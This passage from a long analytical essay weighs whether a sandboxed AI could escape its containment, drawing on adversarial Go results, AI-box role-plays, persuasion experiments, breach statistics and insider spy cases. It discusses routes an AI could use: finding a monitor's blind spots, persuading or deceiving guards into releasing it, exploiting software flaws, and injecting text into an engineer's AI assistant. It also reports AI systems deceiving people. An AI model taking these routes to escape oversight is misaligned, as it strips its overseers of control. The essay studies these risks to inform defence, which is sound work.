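None did. After further training, an attacker won 91% of its games against a strong version of KataGo from December 2023, using a different trick that worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Another attacker used the ring position again and won 56% of its games against a newer version from May 2024, even when KataGo used a very large amount of search.

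In the second repair, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker won 42% of its games at a high search setting. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% at a lower setting. When the defender searched eight times as many positions, that attacker's win rate fell to 4%. The training made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

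The third repair replaced KataGo's neural network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently. The new program played at the level of a top professional but lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about this work, KataGo's developer pointed out that this attack and another new one still relied on a ring of stones. To a person, the variations are nearly the same and about equally easy to handle, but the trained defenders failed to generalise from one to the next.

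Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. But the attacker had the advantage of always training last, against a defender that had stopped learning. The researchers suggest that a defender might do better if it kept learning while under attack.

The Go results, in which a weaker side beat a much stronger one, are partly good news for human guards. The weaker side won because it could practise against a copy of its opponent, and engineers usually have this advantage over a contained system. They can run copies of it as often as they like and look for situations in which it makes mistakes. But the results are equally bad news for an AI monitor, because a contained system that could practise on a copy of the monitor might find a blind spot even if the monitor was more capable. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep the monitor out of the system's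 reach.

### What the games leave out

Most of the games that Engels and colleagues used have fixed rules, as chess does. The exception is Wargames, where players can propose any action and a language model acting as narrator decides what works. The outcome therefore depends partly on which stories the narrator treats as plausible. In 12% of the transcripts, it introduced a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate, apparently taking the name from a character on a chat website. The fictional AI and its monitor also took the same number of turns, which removes any advantage in speed.

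The games also leave out hidden moves, which is a bigger omission. Even in Backdoor Code, where the fault is hidden, the Guard knows what to look for. Engineers monitoring a real sandbox would be watching an agent that does ordinary work nearly all the time. If one action in 10,000 is part of an escape attempt and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every escape action. A Guard's win rate in a game is weak evidence of whether staff would still take the alerts seriously after a month of that.

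Containment is also scored differently. Xiong could lose 14 points and still win the prize, whereas a single escape might be enough to lose control permanently. Engels and colleagues express this risk as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to half. Even if a guard is 400 points better than the system at the task, each escape attempt succeeds with probability 1/11. If the attempts are independent, an escape is more likely than not by the eighth attempt.

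On the other hand, a defender does not need to win. In Jerusalem, the human players scored only 29% of the points at rook odds, but they avoided defeat in 13 of the 31 games, or 42%. Leela often allowed a draw by repetition when it was well behind, and the weaker players tended to accept. For someone guarding a sandbox, the equivalent of a draw is a success, because nothing has got out. Engineers who can cut the connection whenever they become uneasy have an even better option, because the agent doesn't have to agree to it. But they have to become uneasy in time, and most of Leela's wins in Jerusalem came from complicated positions in which a strong player with an extra rook eventually overlooked something.

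## Experiments on persuading the people in charge

Somebody can always open the invented sandbox on purpose. An engineer might add an address to the list the agent may contact, or give the agent a new credential. The sandbox therefore fails if the agent persuades such a person to open it. Claim A gains support if AI systems become steadily more persuasive as they become more capable, and loses some if their persuasiveness levels off.

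### The AI-box game

People who favoured confining an AI used to tell Yudkowsky that they could refuse to let it out, whatever it said. In 2002 he offered to test this in a role-play. He would play the AI, the other person would play its gatekeeper, and they would talk by text in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused at the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. He played for $10 in March and $20 in July, and both gatekeepers let him out.

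He then wrote down fuller rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to the release. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse the release for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can produce an imaginary one, and the game continues as if it worked. Neither player may reveal what they said.

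Yudkowsky later played three more games after people offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. Three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the games were a fair sample. They were not, because his policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine an AI persuading them. The people who offered large stakes seemed to him merely curious. The stakes and the type of player changed together, so nobody can tell which accounts for the losses.

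Later players also volunteered and decided after the game whether to write about it. A player called Tuxedage changed some of the rules and reported two wins, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Another player reported losing as gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. A surprising release makes a better story than two hours of refusals, so published accounts probably overstate how often the AI player wins.

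Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because anyone who read a winning argument could say that it would not have worked on them. But the secrecy means that outsiders cannot rule out that he won with an argument that works only in a game. For instance, a gatekeeper might have given up $10 because they agreed that a reported release would make people take the danger seriously. One person who let Yudkowsky out still supports boxing in some circumstances, so whatever Yudkowsky said was not a general refutation of it.

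Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They still give gatekeepers reason to doubt that they could certainly refuse, since a human playing the AI sometimes persuaded them to let it out. They are weak evidence of how a real guard would act, because a real guard could consult colleagues and would have more to lose than $10. The rules also exclude trickery, which is how the prisoner gets out in Vinge's story.

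A real case involved a much weaker system. In 2022, Google asked the engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine came to believe that the model was sentient and said so publicly, as *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts. He did not release anything, but the case shows that an insider can start acting on a system's behalf even if the system is not especially capable. A system that talks to many people may need to win over only one of them, which is a reason to require two people to approve a release.

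### Larger models and better training

Controlled experiments involve many more people, but the participants have to do much less. In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and researchers compare the ratings of people who received a message or had a conversation with the ratings of people who did not.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 US adults. Each person in the AI group read one message of 150 to 250 words about one of ten policies. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The two most advanced models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than one with only seven billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. No model's messages were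 significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

The researchers first fitted a line in which each tenfold increase in model size adds about 2.9 points. A curve that levels off fitted somewhat better, and the two differ much more in their predictions. Going from 300 billion parameters to 30 trillion would add about 5.8 points on the line but only 1.25 on the curve. The gains may level off because the best models already had the maximum score on the only message feature that significantly predicted persuasiveness, which was whether the message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued the assigned side. A short message may leave little room for anything more sophisticated.

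Conversation leaves more. For Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. The study, which appeared in *Science*, also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

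| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Open models choosing replies with a persuasion predictor | 2.3 |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their *post-training*, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. A developer would need about 160 times the computation to get the same gain from scale alone, at 1.6 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable benefit from scale.

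The persuasion predictor was a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much each reply would change the listener's mind. The system drafted at least twelve replies each turn and sent the one with the highest estimate. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had taken roughly fifty times as much computation to train. A system's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive it could become with a little specialised training. Developers might also provide some of that training by accident if they reward replies that people find convincing.

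The small gain from information about the listener contrasts with a well-known earlier result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, politics and a few similar facts. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

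This experiment does not establish that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, although many readers concluded that they did. The original analysis supported that conclusion, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed the error in September 2026, and the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the facts is no longer statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). Personal information may still help, and a system that had worked beside an engineer for a year would know far more about them than their age and politics.

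Size is also only a rough measure of capability, because developers can improve a model without enlarging it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and how well they change people's opinions, with advanced reasoning models doing best. So persuasiveness seems to rise with capability, slowly with size alone and faster with suitable training. The flat curve for single messages is weak evidence that persuasiveness has a general ceiling.

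### Newer models against expert persuaders

The largest test against skilled humans is from 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, using models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters and a group of professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best could win bonuses of up to £1,000. On political opinions, the AI systems beat every group:

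| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

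The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well across both humans and AI. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and listeners were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

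Engineers designing a sandbox can limit how much text a system sends them and how fast. The experiment suggests that such a limit removes much of the system's advantage without making it any less intelligent. The slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a champion debater, so the limit doesn't make the system harmless.

The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect reliably. Nobody in the study talked with the same AI about the same subject over and over, as an engineer who works with an agent every day would. The researchers leave open whether repeated contact would sustain the effect or add to it.

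A little evidence suggests that AI's persuasive influence may wear off. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, while that of the human partners did not. But Claude was misleading people about half the time, which gave them repeated reasons to distrust it. A single piece of bad advice would be harder to resist from a system that had given good advice for a year.

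### How a guard differs from a survey participant

A guard who breaks a rule may lose a job, or much more if the system is dangerous, while someone who changes an answer about immigration loses nothing. The 2026 experiments went beyond opinions by asking people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7, but people still had very little to lose.

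The quiz participants were in a position closer to a guard's, because they lost money by being wrong and the researchers had warned them that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 46% of the time if the partner was Claude and 35% if it was a human. Some would have chosen wrongly without any help, so the 11-point difference is more informative than either figure. The AI kept an advantage despite the warning and the small incentive.

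Another advantage a guard has over a quiz taker is a rule that settles the matter in advance. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives some reason to think this helps. OpenAI's o3 model persuaded human listeners 66% of the time, against 45% for human persuaders. But when o3 had to persuade a simple program that responded only to particular pieces of information, and first had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders could manage this task. A guard who acts only on specified evidence would be more like the program, though o3 is an old model and newer ones may do as well as humans.

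Average effects can also understate the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose guards' willingness to release a system, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, and only guards above 60 release it. About one guard in 2,300 would do so. If a conversation moved every guard up by 14 points, roughly the AI's average effect in the 2026 study, about one in 120 would, making a release about nineteen times as likely. Nobody knows whether willingness to break a security rule moves as easily as a policy opinion.

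Persuasion can fade with time, but that doesn't help if a guard acts at once. In the 2025 conversation study, more than a third of the effect remained after a month, so a compulsory wait before any release would help mainly by giving colleagues time to object.

Guards usually know that they are talking to an AI, which may make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that they came from a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The topics were mild, such as the best time of day to exercise, so a security guard might react differently.

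The larger difference is deception. In a general discussion of the lab results, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An engineer who approves a harmful software update because the agent described it falsely has not decided to break any rule. Ethical limits keep most experiments from testing deception, but the UK AI Security Institute has reported on an agent that deceived people in 2026. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a covert experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which GPT-4o accounts invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim. They changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users. In a more restrained test by OpenAI, the same model's written arguments had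 ranked at about the 78th percentile.

### Whether anyone has tested a superhuman persuader

Defenders of claim A can reply that all this evidence comes from systems no better than people at persuasion, so it cannot show what a superintelligence would do. Until recently, that was a fair description of the systems. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found no significant difference between models and humans. But AI systems have now beaten world champions at persuasion in short text conversations.

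Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, leading movements and shaping what a whole society takes for granted, and puts current systems somewhere between a median human and a median professional. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and it rests largely on how little influence AI seems to have had outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence in the real world of the abilities that the experiments show, and argues that this is because AI can win a debate but cannot make people listen. Getting people to listen is a real obstacle in a political campaign, but less of one for an agent in a sandbox, because the engineers are paid to read what it writes.

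The stronger version of the reply is that an AI that beats champions by writing faster, but only equals them at their own speed, resembles Vinge's weakly superhuman mind. The argument for claim A requires a strongly superhuman persuader, one that finds words no human would have found, and the experiments show no sign of one. Repeating the speed-limited comparison with each new generation of models might reveal one. If a model limited to 50 words every 90 seconds began to beat the best human persuaders, the amount it wrote could no longer explain its lead.

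## The record of computer break-ins

An agent that cannot persuade an engineer to open its sandbox might still escape through a software flaw. Computer security has about fifty years of evidence on attackers facing defenders who had good reasons to keep them out. This evidence is harder to interpret than chess results, because nobody rated the two sides' skill or knows how many attempts failed. But it comes from real networks, where attackers hide what they are doing and defenders have other work to do.

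### Why one flaw can be enough

Multics was an operating system that let many people share one computer, and security was one of its designers' main aims. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to know whether people with different security clearances could safely use it together, so Paul Karger and Roger Schell tested it by attacking it. Their *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) reports that they needed fairly little effort to find flaws in the hardware, the software and the way people ran the machine. They concluded that Multics was more secure than other systems of its time but not secure enough for people with different clearances to share. In 2002, they judged that the mainstream systems of the day were less secure than the version of Multics they had tested.

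The designers of Multics were among the best in the field, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain their failure. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses a numerical example to explain why good defenders so often lose. Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from the British Army's computer. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to find Paddy's bugs before Paddy can use them. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, so he can do 10 million hours of testing a year.

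In one year, Paddy can expect to find

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug.

Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is only 1%, even though he works ten thousand times as hard as Paddy. He would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding it. (The paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from its inputs. The corrected figures strengthen its point.)

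Many bugs are useless to an attacker like Paddy. If only 1% of all bugs affect security, he must do about a hundred times as much testing to find one he can use, so he has to recruit volunteers or trade information with other groups. The chance that Brian, the defender, has already found that particular bug is still 1%.

Paddy, who is no cleverer than Brian, wins because the product has so many bugs that two people searching it rarely find the same one. Supporters of claim A can fairly say that if a part-time attacker beats an army, a superintelligent one would do so easily. But the example also suggests reducing the number of flaws, a remedy that doesn't depend on the attacker's ability. Anderson mentions two ways to do this. A single repair, such as a new compiler, may remove a whole class of flaws, or designers can make the security-critical part of the system small enough for people to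 find all its bugs, as Klein's team later did with their verified kernel.

Anderson did not expect software companies to build stricter systems any time soon, because such systems are harder to write applications for, and the companies needed to attract developers. He argued more broadly that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. For example, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while British banks could leave the customer to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud, and there is no reason to think that American thieves were less skilled.

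### When the flaws run out

The *offence-defence balance* is what an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what the defender must spend to prevent it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides spend more. One of the paper's models concerns *zero-days*, flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not.

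Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender, searching independently, finds *D* and repairs them. Each flaw that the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one that the defender missed. As long as neither side has run out of flaws to find, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

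| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and then helps the defender. But the defender is safe only after finding nearly all of them. A defender who has found nine flaws out of ten is no better off than one who has found a single flaw, because the attacker has also found nine.

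In the example of Paddy and Brian, multiplying both men's hours by the same factor, as better tools might do, would at first help the attacker. A large enough factor would help the defender instead. After *h* hours of testing, the chance that Brian has missed a given bug is e^(−*h*/1,000,000,000).

| Effort on both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share that Brian misses | Bugs that only Paddy knows |
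|---|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

A hundredfold improvement in testing makes Brian's position much worse, but a thousandfold improvement nearly solves his problem. Anyone who judged the new tools by their early effects would be wrong about their eventual effects.

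The capability gap also stops mattering after enough testing. After about 14 billion hours, Brian would have missed fewer than one bug on average, so Paddy would have almost nothing to find, even with a thousand times Brian's capability. This result expresses the ambitious version of claim C in numbers, and it holds only under the model's assumptions.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, but developers add code all the time. If developers add flaws faster than defenders find them, the defender never reaches the point where more searching by both sides favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides search independently. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

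The assumption that matters most for claim A is that both sides can find the same flaws. If the defender can't understand two of the ten, those two stay open however long the defender searches. This is Vinge's point about the sped-up dog, applied to software. The record can't rule out such flaws, because it contains only flaws that people found themselves or understood once a machine pointed them out.

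### AI that finds flaws for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and maintainers of open-source software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company thought was too good at finding security flaws to release generally. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, and Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that defenders could eventually find every flaw.

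Given Anderson's arithmetic, it is unsurprising that a flaw survived 27 years of expert attention. Mozilla's optimism depends on defenders getting past the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where the attackers' advantage peaks. But that model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, while in practice somebody has to write a repair and everyone who runs the software has to install it. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99% of the flaws its AI model had found were still unrepaired.

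Organisations were slow to repair flaws even before AI added to the backlog. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to TechTarget's account of Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The blog Veritispottr (2026) reports from the same study that the median time for a full fix was 43 days. If the defender in the ten-flaw example found every flaw but repaired only 26% of them, about seven would still be open. Releasing a repair can also help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong.

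The operators of a sandbox can fix security flaws more easily than Mozilla or Microsoft because they run every copy of the software themselves. They can install a repair the same day and remove software that the agent doesn't need. Of all the systems in this record, a small sandbox with one owner is among the most likely to get past the worst of its security flaws.

### What breaches turn on

Most attackers have not needed anything like a 27-year-old zero-day. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in its latest study began with a software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen credentials (passwords and other proofs of identity) for the first time in 19 years. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's security firm Mandiant, gives a similar breakdown of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated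 in 2025. Most of the figures below come from that report, and those for stolen credentials and earlier break-ins come from SecurityWeek.

| How the attackers first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deceptive phone calls | not given separately | 11% |
| An earlier break-in, often by another group | not given separately | 10% |
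| Deceptive emails | not given separately | 6% |

A year earlier, Verizon's figures were 20% for flaws and 22% for credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The change is probably smaller than it looks. Veritispottr says that Verizon moved some credentials cases into a new category for attackers who invent a story. By its count, deceptive messages and misused credentials together account for about 32% of breaches, the same share as flaws. The 13% also covers only the first step of an attack. The password company Passwork, which has an interest in the subject, says that misused credentials were used at some stage in 39% of the breaches.

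Neither company's headline figures separate zero-days from flaws that were already public. The distinction is hard to draw because the same flaw can be a zero-day for some victims and already known by the time others are attacked. For example, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups used before a patch existed and three more used afterwards.

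In 2018, attackers started using a flaw an average of 63 days after its repair came out. By 2025, they started an average of seven days before the repair, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). This is indirect evidence that zero-days have become more important, but the average doesn't show by how much. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for years could pull it below zero even if most attacks came after the repair.

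Verizon's announcement emphasises AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But its researchers attributed the rise in exploited flaws more to organisations falling behind on repairs than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, likewise thinks the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from "fundamental human and systemic failures". However, both companies' figures are for 2025, and the models that can find thousands of flaws arrived in 2026.

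These numbers show that an attacker often needs little skill. They are a poor guide to what a very skilled attacker could do, because an easy break-in doesn't reveal the limits of the attacker's skill.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant also measures the time between a break-in and its discovery. The median has fallen greatly since the firm's first annual report in 2011. RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before* compares the median in that report with the one for 2020, and Google Cloud gives the medians for 2022 and 2023.

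| Year | Median days until discovery |
|---|---|
| 2011 (first report) | 416 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Defenders have improved, finding 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, compared with 6% in the first report. But part of the fall in the median time intruders stay hidden comes from a shift in crime towards ransomware. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and demand payment, so they have to announce themselves, and in 2025 they were the first to tell the victim in 44% of such cases. Intruders who want to stay hidden still do so for much longer, with a median of 122 days for espionage and an average of 393 days for intrusions involving one especially stealthy program. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intruder, they could no longer see how it got in.

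The difference between 14 days and 122 partly reflects the intruders' different aims. Spies are probably more skilled than the average extortionist, but an intruder who never makes a demand would go unnoticed for longer at any level of skill.

Even 14 days is too slow to stop an attacker. Companies hire Mandiant's staff to attack them as a test, and these attackers need five to seven days on average to get what they came for. In the earlier notation, *T* is about six days and *d* about fourteen, so the typical defender in Mandiant's files starts to respond more than a week after such an attacker would have finished. Detection should be far faster with an automatic monitor on a small sandbox than on an office network full of people doing unpredictable things, but given these figures, it would be unwise to assume that someone will notice an escape in time.

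Attackers have also become faster through better organisation, without becoming cleverer. One group often breaks in and passes the access on to another, which does the serious damage. In 2022 the median time before this hand-off was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the groups had started to arrange it in advance instead of selling the access on a market afterwards. Security teams therefore lost nearly all of the working day they used to have to deal with a minor alert.

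### Lapsus$ and Stuxnet

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, based mainly in Britain and Brazil, that broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) reported eight to ten known members, several of them juveniles. The BBC, quoted in Lanterman (2023), reported that the gang was "thought to mostly be teenagers". The group deceived employees, bought stolen logins and sometimes went in through a supplier the victim had not considered a risk, but used no new zero-days.

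The victims had large security budgets and professional staff, so on most measures they were more capable than the attackers. The attackers' advantage was access. Anyone could buy a working login on criminal markets, and Lapsus$ openly advertised for insiders at the companies it was targeting. The weakest barriers were login checks that relied on a text message or phone call.

Lapsus$ also failed in some of its attacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations with several mature layers of defence withstood them best. The most resilient used an app or a physical token for logins, or had systems that quickly detected suspicious account activity. Those with a rehearsed response plan suffered much less damage when someone did get in. The attackers were the same people each time, so barriers, monitoring and response must account for much of the difference in outcomes, although the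 group may also have tried harder against some targets.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the worm used four zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in Windows, an unusually large number for one operation. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to remove about a thousand centrifuges. A small antivirus company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to computers unrelated to the plant.

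This is the best evidence in the record that a strong barrier can fail against a capable enough opponent. The barrier failed because the plant still needed files and equipment from outside, and people carried them in. An AI system's sandbox has the same weakness if its engineers move anything between it and other machines. Defenders of claim A could also point to the monitoring, since the staff watched the damage happen without recognising it as an attack.

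But the attackers had more than intelligence in the narrow sense. They had spies, money and years to prepare, and the New York Times reported in 2011 that they had tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. A program in a sandbox could not do that, however well it reasoned. Isolation also made the attack slow and expensive, which is the main purpose of a barrier. Lapsus$ attacked dozens of companies in a few months, while two of the world's most capable states spent years reaching one plant. Iran then replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

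### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

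The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element in the hack was Binance's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI.

If that is right, AI mattered in the theft because it gave the thieves access. When a company gives a tool credentials and permission to act, an attacker who gains control of the tool can do whatever it is allowed to do. The tool's intelligence may not have helped the thieves at all. They might also have found another way in without the tool, since they had prepared for months and were willing to stage fake interviews.

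The case matters for containment because the agent in the sandbox may not be the only AI system involved. If the engineers use an AI assistant that can change the sandbox's settings, the agent only needs to get the assistant to read text the agent has written, rather than persuade an engineer.

### The attacks that nobody reports

All of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody discovered and chose to disclose. The Cyber Safety Review Board complained of "chronic underreporting" by private companies, and some organisations that Lapsus$ had attacked declined to take part in its review. Mandiant sees only the cases that clients bring to it. Companies have no reason to call an investigator about an attack they blocked at the login page, and they can't report a spy in their network whom they haven't detected.

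The record leaves out failed attempts, so it is hard to tell from the record how much skill helps. Suppose ordinary criminals make 10,000 attempts and succeed in 1% of them, while highly skilled attackers make 100 attempts and succeed in half. The record would contain 100 breaches by ordinary criminals and only 50 by skilled attackers, even though each attempt by a skilled attacker was fifty times as likely to succeed. The large share of breaches that rely on stolen passwords and old flaws therefore supports the claim that skill is often unnecessary, but it is little evidence for or against claim A, that enough skill would always succeed.

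The record also makes attackers look more capable than they are, because most of them can choose their victims. If each of a hundred companies has a 2% chance of falling to a gang, and the chances are independent, the gang has an 87% chance of getting into at least one. An agent in a single sandbox can't move on to an easier one. But a developer loses this protection by running thousands of agents in identical sandboxes, because they all share the same flaws.

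Almost every intruder in the record was a person trying to get in from outside, with recent exceptions such as the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026. A contained agent starts inside, with permission to run code. The hacking group Lapsus$ had to deceive or bribe someone to get that far. But a contained agent has a harder time hiding, because it is the only occupant of its sandbox and the engineers know roughly what it is supposed to be doing, whereas an intruder in an office network can hide among thousands of employees with odd habits.

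## Spies, conquests and wars between unequal sides

The closest human counterpart to an AI agent in a sandbox is the *insider*, someone who already has legitimate access to the system they harm. For broader comparisons, people who fear AI point to small bands of conquerors who overthrew empires. Sceptics can point to poor countries that beat great powers, and to employers who routinely hire people who know more than they do.

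### A spy inside the FBI

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in November 1979. He stopped and restarted several times before the FBI arrested him in February 2001. By then he had handed over thousands of pages of secret documents and the identities of dozens of informants, at least three of whom had been executed for spying.

*A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes Hanssen as a mediocre agent with extraordinary access. In New York, he spent hours reading files on Soviet espionage in a closed file room that nobody monitored. Later the FBI gave him a computer connected to its case database, which contained thousands of classified documents he had no need to see.

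The database could record who searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after someone made an allegation. Hanssen ran thousands of improper searches, including for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. He would have struggled to explain these to an auditor. When technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he said he had needed it to connect a printer, and nobody investigated further. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house, and the supervisor dismissed the concern.

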